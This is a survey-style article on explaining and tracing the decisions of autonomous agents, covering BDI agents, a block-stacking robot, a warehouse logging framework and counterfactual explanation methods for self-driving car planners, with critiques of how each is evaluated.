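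At each level, a narrative lists the events in order, and an explanation function selects the events that caused a given event. Mapping rules build higher-level events from patterns of lower-level ones. The prototype produces the first two levels.

The quality of an explanation depends on how the programmer defines a causal link. At the implementation level, Yan and colleagues use what they call a "first trivial" function, which links an event to the nearest goal within the same intention. Jo's trip would then be explained by the goal of getting coffee, which would explain a trip to the kitchen just as well. At the design level, the function links an action to the intention behind it and the intention to a goal. The resulting explanation is better but still leaves out money and Ann.

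Other readers may want to know whether the agent behaved as its designers intended. In *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025) rebuilt the coffee agent so that its answers refer to written requirements. For each decision, the agent records what triggered it, which beliefs it consulted, which criteria it applied and what it did. The criteria include the identifier of a requirement, such as the one stating that the kitchen plan is applicable when a staff card is available.

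When someone asks why the agent selected kitchen coffee, a program retrieves the record and the requirement, and checks that the decision complied with it. The answer lists the agent's beliefs that it had no money, a staff card was available and Ann was out, and includes a reference to the requirement. These beliefs fully explain the choice because they ruled out every other branch.

Rodriguez and colleagues call such explanations "fully traceable" in the software engineer's sense, which includes requirements, unlike the 2021 definition. The link to requirements is still valuable because an agent can follow its program perfectly even when the program is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues planted a range of errors in the system and report that its monitoring detected them.

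### Reading reasons from what actually ran

A goal tree shows what an agent could do in general. If the agent repeats a step many times, the tree alone can't distinguish the third repetition from the fourth. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, therefore build explanations from each particular use of a plan, with its time attached. They write the three kinds of reason as

D:(G, t)  
B:(C, t)  
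V:(P₁ < P₂, t)

where D is a desire for goal G, B is a belief in condition C, V is a preference for plan P₂ over plan P₁, and t is the time at which the reason contributed.

In their example, a cleaning robot checks a series of places for garbage. It finds none at time 1 and moves on, then picks some up at time 2. An excerpt from the explanation of the pick-up has eight entries. Two record the beliefs that there was no garbage at time 1 and some at time 2. Five list nested goals. The last records that the plan for a place without garbage did not apply at time 2, which repeats the second belief in another form. Without the times, the two beliefs would contradict each other.

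Winikoff and colleagues argue that this method guarantees faithful explanations because the reasons come from what the agent did when it ran. Their handling of preferences supports the argument. Jason, the language they use, picks the first applicable plan in the order the plans are written, as Gwendolen does by default, so calling that order a preference would be inventing a motive. Their explainer for Jason reports a preference only when the program contains further information about one. Otherwise, it cites the conditions that failed for earlier plans.

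The guarantee still rests on several assumptions. The explainer is a separate program, so it can be only as accurate as the record it receives. For the cleaning robot, the researchers translated that record by hand because they had not yet written the component that converts Jason's traces. The explainer only partly handles plans that start when a belief changes. Winikoff and colleagues add that their simplifying assumptions may produce extra reasons but never incorrect ones. But an extra reason can still mislead someone looking for the cause, as Ann's absence shows.

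The method also needs plans with a stable structure. Some newer BDI agents use a language model to generate their plans, and Winikoff and colleagues warn that this may weaken traceability.

### Why this and not that

Long answers make it hard to find the reason a user wants. In the 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Winikoff shortens them by letting the user name an alternative, as in "Why did you do X instead of F?" The program then finds where the paths to X and F separate in the goal tree and leaves out reasons that apply only above that point.

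Suppose the agent gets its own staff card and makes kitchen coffee. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive answer keeps only the second and fifth parts of the full answer. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. Once the full answer had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same however long the full answer became.

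The filter helps less with a choice near the top of the tree. Under these rules, the question "Why did you go to the shop instead of Ann's office?" still produces all four of Jo's beliefs, goals and preferences, including the preference for shop coffee over kitchen coffee, which is irrelevant to the office.

A contrastive answer also doesn't state what would have happened in other circumstances. Winikoff lists "what if" questions as future work. They may be more useful for tracing than contrastive questions, because "What if Ann had been in?" is the question that distinguishes the two versions of Jo.

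### What people prefer

Three surveys tested how people react to these explanations. In the first, 109 people recruited online read about the coffee agent, learned which coffee it had fetched and ranked five explanations. Winikoff and colleagues report that the two ranked highest were one that combined beliefs with valuings and one that compared the options in concrete terms (for example, the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's).

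In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) followed this with a survey about SAM, an imaginary phone assistant. Participants imagined that they normally walk or cycle home, but that SAM has just bought them a bus ticket. They then rated and ranked five explanations made from different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and links to later steps.

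People most preferred the explanation that contained only beliefs and valuings. Next came the one with all four elements and the one with valuings alone, and last came the two without valuings. A statistical model of the rankings estimated how each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

| Element | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Valuings | +1,002.3% |
| Beliefs | +127% |
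| Desires | +71.6% |
| Links | −68.65% |

Valuings therefore multiplied the odds by about eleven. The figure for links is less certain because only one explanation contained a link, and that explanation was also the longest.

These rankings don't show which explanation best reveals the cause. In one of Winikoff and Sidorenko's sample explanations, SAM buys the ticket because no bicycle is available, money is available, and the bus is quicker than walking. People ranked explanations with valuings alone above those with beliefs alone. But someone who hears only that the bus is quicker than walking won't learn about the missing bicycle, which may have determined the choice. Survey participants were asked whether the explanations were believable, acceptable and comprehensible, but not what SAM would have done if a bicycle had been available.

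In the 2026 study, Winikoff separated preference from effectiveness and measured effectiveness mainly through trust. He received 161 responses and analysed 104 of them. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. Afterwards, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions.

People favoured the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. The contrastive version produced more trust. On a five-point scale, its median trust scores were 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for the full version.

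Participants who saw contrastive explanations also felt they understood the system better, but only in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence after six tests. They were more confident that the system had acted correctly in two scenarios.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

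Of the excluded participants, 27 were dropped because their short and long trust ratings disagreed. Trust was also one of the main outcomes, so this filter could have affected the trust comparison.

In these scenarios, a short answer can omit the cause a person is looking for. When the pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but someone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready. When the drone headed for a charging station, the contrastive explanation was that it was not yet there, which left out its low battery. In both cases people preferred the full version. Winikoff thinks the first contrast may not have matched the alternative people had in mind, and recommends letting users state that alternative themselves.

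Ratings can miss mistakes in explanations. In two of the test scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations mistakenly cited a task to guide the responder. Participants gave ratings but did not have to identify the cause of an action, so the study could not show whether the mistake misled anyone. The test proposed for RescueBot would also work with the coffee agent.

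### Where the beliefs come from

Jo's goal tree has no step for finding out whether Ann is in, so Jo already believes that Ann is out when choosing where to get coffee. Suppose Jo prefers Ann's coffee to the shop's, and the belief came from an out-of-date calendar while Ann was at her desk all along. Jo's answer then gives the real reason for the trip but misleads the listener about where Ann was, as with the oven mistaken for a person.

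A counterfactual test can show whether Jo's choice depends on where Ann is or on where Jo believes she is. Jo still goes to the shop if Ann moves in or out of her office while the calendar stays the same, but goes to the office if the calendar is corrected. The answer doesn't mention the calendar.

The other systems go somewhat further back. Rodriguez and colleagues can explain some beliefs by other beliefs, for instance that the battery is low because its charge is 20%. *AgentSpeaX* can do this for simple rules, but not for longer or branching chains of inference. Koeman and colleagues trace a belief only as far as a percept or the start of the program. Dennis and Oren do the same, and point out that a percept comes from outside the BDI system. In the rover example, the human learns that the robot perceived unsafe terrain, but not whether it saw a rock or a shadow. To tell which, the robot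 would have to store the observation behind the belief and, if it has many components, record which one supplied the observation.

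## A robot that traces its beliefs back to what it saw

A user who knows which belief led to a robot's decision may still need to know where that belief came from. Verhagen and colleagues argue that systems sometimes have to explain their goals and knowledge as well as their actions, so that people can understand the systems more fully.

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that can explain its beliefs. It is a Baxter, a two-armed robot that stacks blocks, mugs and other objects on a table. Vision software turns its camera images into statements such as "the green can is on the white block", and a logic program reasons with these statements.

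### Working back through the rules

The program has three kinds of rule. A causal law gives the effect of an action: if the robot puts A down on B, then A is on B. A state constraint links facts that hold at the same time: if B is below A, then A is above B. An executability condition rules an action out: the robot can't pick up an object that is below another one. In logical notation, this last rule is

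¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(below(A, B), I)

Here ¬ means "not", the arrow means "if", and I is a time step. The conclusion comes before the arrow and the condition after it.

The robot keeps a history of its observations and actions. From the history and the rules, the program works out an "answer set", which lists what the robot believes at each step. It can then explain a belief, or an action the robot didn't take, as follows:

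1. Find the rules whose conclusion matches the belief or action.
2. Fill in the objects and the time step, and check in the answer set whether each rule's conditions held.
3. For each rule that passes, add a branch to a tree and attach the conditions.
4. Treat each condition as a new belief to explain, and repeat until no more rules apply.

A branch typically ends at an observation, an initial belief or one of the robot's own actions.

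A BDI trace stores the plan the agent selected, whereas this procedure reconstructs the links afterwards. A branch therefore shows that a belief follows from the rules and other beliefs, but the robot may have acquired the belief in another way. For example, a robot that puts a ball on a cube and then looks at it has two reasons to believe the ball is there. If several branches support a belief, the program picks one at random, according to *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, a longer account of the system by Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis.

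One tree in the longer paper contains a circle, in which the purple cube is below the blue one because the blue one is above it, and the blue one is above because the purple one is below. Another branch leads to the useful answer, the moment when the robot put the blue cube down, but the four steps include no rule for preferring that branch.

### The white block and the green can

In one simulated scene, the robot has to put a pitcher on a red block. It carries out six actions:

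| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | pick up the green can |
| 1 | put the green can on the table |
| 2 | pick up the white block |
| 3 | put the white block on the green can |
| 4 | pick up the pitcher |
| 5 | put the pitcher on the red block |

A person asks for a description of the plan, and the robot lists these actions. The person then asks why it picked up the green can at step 0. The robot answers that it had to pick up the white block, which was below the can. To find this reason, the program looks for a condition that held at step 0, would have blocked a later action, and was gone by step 1. This is close to a counterfactual test, since the rules imply that the robot couldn't have picked up the white block with the can still on it.

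When the person asks why the robot didn't put the white block on the mug, it answers that the mug has an irregular surface. Like Ann's absence in the coffee example, the irregular surface rules out one option but doesn't show that the robot would otherwise have taken it.

The next question is why the robot believed that the white block was below the green can at the start. The robot answers that it observed this at step 0, so the chain has only one link.

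The chain is longer when the person asks why the robot didn't pick up the white block at step 0:

- The robot couldn't pick it up because it was below the green can.
- It was below the green can because the can was on top of it.
- The robot observed the can there at step 0.

The robot answers with only the observation, and the listener has to supply the rule that connects it to the decision. In both papers, the logical statement at the end of this chain reverses the objects, putting the white block on the can. This is probably a misprint, since the robot's answer fits the scene.

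An engineer could test the answer by removing the can from the starting scene and rerunning the planner. The white block was presumably on the red block, where the pitcher had to go, so without the can the robot would pick up the white block at step 0. The can's position therefore passes the counterfactual test.

Finally, the person asks why the robot didn't pick up the green can at step 5. The robot answers that the white block was on the can. When the person asks why it believed that, it says it put the block there at step 4. But if the first action is step 0, as in the earlier questions, the robot put the block there at step 3 and was holding the pitcher by step 5. The longer paper lists a rule against picking up one object while holding another, so the robot couldn't have picked up the can even without the block on it. It also had no need to, because it had already moved the can out of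 the way.

The white block was a real obstacle, but a person who infers that the robot would have picked up the can if the block hadn't been there is wrong. In another scene, the robot gives a better answer when asked why it didn't pick up a toy pig, saying that the pig was unrelated to the goal.

### Learning a missing rule

The robot can trace its belief about the white block to its own action only if it knows that putting A down on B results in A being on B. If it lacks such a rule, it can learn one from surprises. When an expected effect fails to appear, the robot probably lacks a rule about when the action is impossible. When an unexpected effect appears, it probably lacks a causal law.

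The robot then simulates the action from different starting states and records the relevant facts and whether the surprise occurred. It uses these examples to build a decision tree, which sorts them by yes-or-no questions such as whether the object is below another one. A path through the tree becomes a candidate rule if at least 95% of the examples at its end agree and enough examples support it. The robot checks candidates against new examples and keeps those it finds repeatedly. Rules that it neither uses nor relearns lose strength over time, and it eventually deletes them.

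Tracing is harder when the robot's rules change. If the robot explains an old belief with its current rules, it may use a rule it didn't have at the time, or lack one it has since deleted. A reliable trace would also need to record which rules the robot had at each step.

To test the learning, Mota and Sridharan removed five rules and ran the procedure 20 times. The robot recovered 78% of the missing rules, and 69% of the rules it learned exactly matched a missing one. These figures rose to 95% and 96% when the researchers also accepted rules with irrelevant extra conditions.

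The longer paper reports a larger evaluation, with 200 plans and 800 questions for real scenes and as many again for simulated ones. In real scenes, learning the missing rules cut the share of incorrect plans from 49% to zero. Mota and colleagues also compared the facts in each answer with the facts they expected. Precision is the share of facts in the answers that they expected, and recall is the share of expected facts that the answers included. The results for real scenes were:

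| Question | Precision, rules missing | Precision, rules learned | Recall, rules missing | Recall, rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 79% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Why this action? | 76% | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Why not that action? | 97% | 97% | 64% | 100% |
| Why this belief? | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

The researchers produced the expected answers partly by hand and partly by automatically selecting relevant facts. High scores therefore show that the program retrieves the facts its designers consider relevant, but not that changing those facts would have changed the robot's behaviour or that a user could find the cause from the answers.

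The facts themselves may also be wrong, as in the example of the oven mistaken for a person. This robot misidentified spatial relations about 15% of the time.

### A warehouse robot with a record of every decision

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes recording the links while the robot runs instead of reconstructing them afterwards. The framework, TRACE, has four layers:

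- **Semantic perception** identifies objects and stores which sensors contributed to each identification, how much, and from which region.
- **Belief reasoning** estimates what the sensors can't detect directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked, and links each estimate to the evidence for it.
- **Action synthesis** selects an action and stores the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have led to a different one.
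- **Execution verification** compares what the robot did with what it intended, and adds a time-stamped record.

In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and the collision risk is 0.70. The record of this decision links a laser scan to a cluster of points, then to the label "pedestrian", a distance, a risk and finally the decision to stop. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2.

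Those two conditions are more informative than anything Mota and Sridharan's robot offers, but they are still predictions that someone has to check. They can also conflict, because the robot calculates the risk from the distance, so moving the worker further away changes both. If the worker were 2.5 metres away and the risk fell to 0.1, one condition would predict that the robot slows down and the other that it continues. An engineer could find out what the robot would do by rerunning the simulation with the worker in the new position.

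Temel scores the records with three measures:

Evidence traceability = factors with a recorded link to sensor evidence / all factors in the decision

Temporal continuity = 1 − (time without records / total time)

Decision reconstructability = share of decisions whose log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason

TRACE scored 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1% respectively over 500 decision cycles, 100 in each of five scenarios. Temel estimated the comparison scores for other explanation methods rather than running those methods.

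The TRACE scores depend heavily on failure rates that Temel chose for the simulation. The program cut off the stated reason in 2% of cases and timed out before producing the alternative conditions in 2.5%. Temel reports that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, or 4.6%, close to the two rates combined. That would make reconstructability 95.4%, but the published score is 98.1%. The published score fits the 2% rate alone, perhaps because the formula doesn't require the alternative conditions.

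Even a perfect score would not show what caused the robot's decision. Suppose the robot stops for anything within 2 metres, whether a person or a box. The record could list "pedestrian" as a factor in the decision and link it to the laser scan, which would earn full marks for evidence traceability. But the robot would have stopped for a box too, so the label did not affect the decision. Reconstructability has a similar weakness, because a false reason counts as much as a true one.

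A better way to measure this would be to change the linked evidence, rerun the decision and count how often the result matches the record's prediction. This requires detailed records, which Temel estimates at 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. To save space, Temel proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours and then only summaries of routine decisions. After that, an investigator might not have enough information to rerun a routine decision.

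### Where the rules run out

Rule-based tracing stops at learned perception. A neural vision module uses a large number of learned weights to convert an image into a label such as "pedestrian", and it has no readable rule that could be used to add the next branch of the tree. The trace can show the image and the label, but not what in the image produced the label.

Mota and Sridharan's robot also discards information at this boundary. Its vision software gives each observation a probability, and the logic program treats those of about 0.9 or higher as certain. A doubtful observation and a very clear one can therefore look the same in an explanation. When its rules give no answer, the robot uses neural networks to judge whether objects are hidden or stacks are unstable. Mota and colleagues suggest that rules learned from the same images help people understand these networks, but a rule and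 a network can give the same answer for different reasons.

Software engineers face a similar problem when they trace a safety requirement to the code that implements it. In the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), Markus Borg asks what happens when such a link ends in a deep neural network. Engineers could extend the trace to the network's architecture, its weights or even particular training examples. These all help document how the network was made, but a list of weights won't help a user understand why the network mistook a shadow for a person.

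Better records don't correct bad perception either. Li (2026), in *CoreSense*, tested a program that decides whether a robot has enough consistent evidence to proceed. All of its decision records passed a check for completeness. Given a dataset's own labels, the program never let the robot proceed when it should have held back. But when a vision model classified 40 sets of real camera images as normal or faulty episodes, it got only 22 right (55%). The program still avoided unsafe decisions, but only by also blocking all 20 normal episodes.

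Perception errors are harder to notice when the decision is correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that has to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If its training rewards only correct driving decisions, its "red light" label may come to cover pedestrians too. The car then stops for a pedestrian and explains that it saw a red light. The label produced the decision, but a passenger would infer the wrong cause. Showing the system a pedestrian with no red light would expose the error. Mota and Sridharan's robot is less prone to this mistake because it learns what spatial words mean from labelled images.

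People can run counterfactual tests on a vision module without understanding its weights. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places learned perception on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which covers statistical association. Questions about whether X caused Y belong on the top rung, which covers what would have happened otherwise. An engineer can investigate whether the can caused the label by editing the can out of the image and rerunning the same vision software. If the software still reports a can on the block, something else in the image is enough to produce the label.

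A robot could automate some of this work. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí et al., 2026) gives each part of a home robot its own explainer and sends each question to the most suitable one. The explainer for the robot's requests for human help can state how the outcome would have differed if a particular value had changed. Across 180 combinations of scenarios and questions, this modular design identified root causes significantly better than the alternatives tested. None of its five explainers is dedicated to vision, but a designer could add one that edits images and reports which changes alter the label. To use it, Mota and Sridharan's robot would have to store the camera image with each observation, because the explainer could not work from a statement such as "the green can is on the white block" alone.

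## A self-driving car whose causes are found by simulating alternatives

Editing an image and rerunning the vision software can show which part of the image mattered. Engineers can test a whole planner the same way. IGP2, a planner for self-driving cars, predicts where nearby vehicles are heading, simulates many sequences of manoeuvres, and picks one that scores well on measures such as travel time and avoiding collisions. Unlike the coffee agent, it has no plan with a written condition such as "the vehicle ahead is braking", so engineers have to experiment to find out why it changed lane.

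*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA, a system that runs such experiments. In one scenario, a simulated car is approaching a junction when another vehicle, vehicle 1, cuts in front of it and slows to turn right. The car moves into the left lane.

When a passenger asks why the car is changing lanes, CEMA's answer is that this will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why changing lanes will save time, the answer is that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right, so it will be slower than the car. The passenger can also ask what the car would have done if vehicle 1 hadn't pulled in, and the answer is that it would have gone straight on.

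### Rewinding the drive

CEMA starts from a record of every vehicle's position, heading, speed and acceleration. The record contains no reasons. To find some, CEMA works as follows:

1. It rewinds the record to a moment before the lane change. To find the car's aims, it stops just before the manoeuvre. To find causes in the traffic, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action, so that what vehicle 1 did earlier can vary too.
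2. It simulates 100 possible futures from that moment. In each one, it draws a destination and route for every other vehicle at random from IGP2's predictions, and IGP2 drives the car.
3. For each future, it records whether the car changes lane, what the other vehicles do, and how the car scores on each of its aims, such as a short travel time.
4. It compares the futures that contain the lane change with those that don't.

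The second step needs an adjustment, because IGP2 may give a possible route a probability close to zero. If a vehicle has d routes and IGP2 gives route i the probability θᵢ, CEMA uses

(θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

with α set to 0.1. Suppose IGP2 is certain which of three routes vehicle 1 will take. The adjusted probabilities are about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.08. Without the adjustment, vehicle 1 would turn right in all 100 futures, and CEMA would have nothing to compare them with.

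The following counts are invented to show how the comparison works. They include a second vehicle, which is driving behind the car.

| Factor | Lane changes in futures with the factor | Lane changes in futures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 slows down | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Vehicle 2 speeds up | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

The lane change goes with vehicle 1's slowing and has nothing to do with vehicle 2. CEMA measures this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and ranks the factors by their weights. If slowing were the only factor in the regression, its weight would be the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

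ln[(48/12) / (4/36)] = ln 36 ≈ 3.6

The weight for vehicle 2 would be ln 1, or 0. CEMA does this separately for the time before the manoeuvre and the time from its start. It can therefore identify both vehicle 1's higher speed as it cuts in and its slowing down a moment later. These would partly cancel out in an average over both periods.

To find the aims, CEMA compares average scores. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the car takes 14 seconds to reach its goal in the 52 futures with a lane change and 17 seconds in the other 48, and that the collision rate is the same in both groups. Travel time shows the largest difference, so CEMA reports it as the aim.

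Both results need some caution. The three seconds are an effect of changing lane, but an action can have effects that played no part in the choice. To confirm that travel time was the reason, an engineer would have to remove it from the planner's objectives and see whether the car still changed lane.

The 100 futures differ in many ways at once, so the result about vehicle 1 isn't quite a counterfactual test either. If vehicle 1 slows down only in the futures where it turns right, an engineer can't tell from the counts whether the car is responding to the slowing or to the turn. The engineer could separate the two by making vehicle 1 brake and then continue straight.

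### How CEMA performed

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios and report that the causes it found agreed with expert explanations in all of them. The explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, and two of its authors also worked on CEMA. The agreement shows that CEMA reproduces what IGP2's designers think the planner is doing, which is useful but is not an independent check.

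CEMA also worked on crowded roads. The researchers added two lanes to the lane-change scenario and raised the number of vehicles to 20. This produced 180 candidate factors, most of them irrelevant, but CEMA still ranked the original causes highest. The ranking stayed stable when they used as few as five simulated futures, or raised α until every predicted route was almost equally likely.

Two surveys then tested the explanations on people. In the first, 54 participants watched animations of driving scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 others rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's scored significantly higher when participants didn't know which were which, and about the same as the human ones when CEMA's were marked in bold. Participants who answered questions about trust after seeing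 the explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher than those who answered beforehand. As with the coffee agent, participants weren't asked what the car would have done if vehicle 1 had kept its speed.

### A causal model of the planner's calculation

The missing test of the car's aims requires access to the planner itself. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, present a method that uses such access. It applies to planners that solve a Markov decision process, which is a description of a problem as a set of states, the actions available, the probability of each result and the reward for it. The planner works out how good each state is with the equation

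V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that step. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Nashed and colleagues turn this calculation into a structural causal model like the sprinkler's, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The variables are the rewards, probabilities and values. A separate model covers the facts that make up the current state, such as the robot's location. They can then use Halpern and Pearl's definition to test whether a particular reward caused the planner to choose an action. Each cause gets a responsibility score between 0 and 1, which is lower if the action changes only when other variables also change.

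One of their examples is a robot on a grid that can break down, repair itself or head for one of four goals. At a junction, it goes left. When repairs cost the robot one point, the 80-point reward at one of the goals is among the causes of the turn, with a score of 0.30. When repairs earn it two points, that reward stops being a cause, because the robot goes left to reach a place where it can repair itself over and over and will never visit the goal. An observer would see the same left turn in both cases and could easily infer the wrong purpose.

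The researchers also showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a highway, each with seven explanations to rank. Four came from the causal method and three from older methods based on rules of thumb. For every type of information, people preferred the causal version. In one case, an older method's explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

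The drawback is the amount of computation required. In the worst case, the number of combinations to check for facts about the state grows as 2 to the power of twice the number of facts. Ten facts give about a million combinations and 20 give about a trillion, before counting the values each fact can take. Nashed and colleagues offer approximations for large problems, for continuous quantities such as speed, and for tasks with no fixed end, but these may miss causes. The method also explains only the planner's calculation, so if the planner has the wrong probability for vehicle 1 turning right, the explanation will include the same error.

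### Letting a language model choose the experiments

CEMA draws its alternatives at random, but *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, in which a language model chooses them. The model reads a text description of the drive and the user's question, then requests a simulation. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle do something different at a given time, or query what a vehicle was doing. The simulator returns the result as text, and the model drafts an explanation. This repeats until the model stops or reaches ten rounds.

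In the lane-change scenario, the car stays in its lane when vehicle 1 is removed, and it slows down when forced to stay behind vehicle 1. These are proper counterfactual tests, and they improve the language model's explanation. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the car moved left because vehicle 1 had gone ahead and created space. With the simulator, it wrote that the car moved to avoid a conflict with vehicle 1 and keep its speed.

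The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, stood in for human judges. It compared each explanation with an expert's to score its correctness from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to pick the car's next action from four options.

| Language model | Correctness, model alone | Correctness, with AXIS | Next action, model alone | Next action, with AXIS |
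|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 59% | 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but AXIS had an advantage in the comparison because it produces an explanation in every round and the table uses the one that scored best on correctness and preference combined, whereas each model alone had one attempt. Most of the gains are also within the margin of error. With no explanation, the judge picked the right next action 53% of the time, so for three of the five models the AXIS explanations gave the judge little or no help. The judge did get better at identifying the car's goal for four models.

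AXIS did badly when other drivers behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone obeys the rules of the road, so they never requested a simulation in which someone broke them. When the researchers told the models that some vehicles might be hidden, the models either missed the causes involving those vehicles or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden.

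*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) provides further evidence that language models are unreliable at singling out causes in traffic. In its experiments, driving models that combine vision and language changed their decisions about equally often whether the researchers masked an object that mattered or one that didn't, whereas people changed theirs only when the object mattered. This is a good reason to have a simulator supply the evidence, but in AXIS the language model still decides which evidence to collect.

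### Why people like purposes

CEMA gives the car's aim first and mentions the traffic only if the passenger asks again. This order fits people's preferences, according to *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The study extended the CEMA surveys to 14 scenarios. The 54 participants who wrote explanations had to say why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the surroundings influenced it, and what change would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations.

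Raters gave slightly lower scores to answers about what would have made the car act differently. The best predictor of a high score was how much an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whether the writers thought the car was self-driving or ordinary made no difference.

This preference is a problem for tracing. Explanations that people wrote when asked about the car's purpose were significantly less likely to mention other road users. "To reach the goal sooner" fits almost any lane change, and a passenger given only that explanation learns nothing about vehicle 1 or the percept that triggered the manoeuvre. The form that raters liked least, "if vehicle 1 hadn't braked, the car would have stayed in its lane", is the one that someone could check by rerunning the planner.

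A stated purpose can include what the car was responding to. One of the top-rated explanations, at 4.8 out of 5, was that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and protect the pedestrians who were crossing. Nearly three quarters of the explanations combined at least two types of reason. CEMA could likewise output that the car changed lane to avoid getting stuck behind a braking vehicle, which would give the passenger both the aim and a cause to check. The research leaves open whether explanations by purpose help people to predict a car's behavior or work out what happened.

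### What the answer depends on

A simulation can only show the effects of changes someone chose to make. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. If an engineer removes either vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so neither seems to matter, as with the two smoke detectors. Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with an empty road and adding one vehicle at a time, which shows that each is enough to make the car wait.

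Adding has the opposite weakness, because it also counts backups that had no effect. The locked-out smoke detector would pass this test, since it would have opened the valve in an otherwise smoke-free building. Adding vehicles one at a time also misses pairs that matter only together, such as one vehicle that blocks the car's lane and another that blocks its way out.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) uses both starting points to analyse crashes, each for a different purpose. In its example, a simulated car with a neural controller hits an obstacle on a track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. Removing obstacle 3 from the full track doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it, but removing both 1 and 3 does.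 An engineer can therefore use obstacles 3, 5 and 6 to recreate the crash, or remove 1 and 3 to avoid it. Neither explanation could include a tight bend, because only obstacles were considered as possible causes.

CEMA's list has a similar gap. For each vehicle, it covers only acceleration, speed relative to the car, stopping and the type of manoeuvre, so a brake light or a wet road can't appear in the answer, however much it influenced the planner. The simulations also begin from the vehicles' positions and speeds, which CEMA takes as correct, so a tracking error would mislead the passenger as the oven mistaken for a person would. To trace the decision to a percept, an engineer would have to start the simulation from the camera or laser data.

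Learned planners add another difficulty, because their output can change for no good reason. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and reran a neural planner called PlanT 2.0. They found that merely listing the same objects in a different order could change the planned speed or path. They therefore count an object as relevant only if removing it has a larger effect than 99% of these reorderings:

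R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m) > 1

If removing a vehicle changes the planned speed by 3 m/s and the path by 0.3 m, R is 1.5, which meets the threshold for counting the vehicle as a cause. The threshold helps engineers avoid mistaking noise for a cause, but they will miss some small, real effects.

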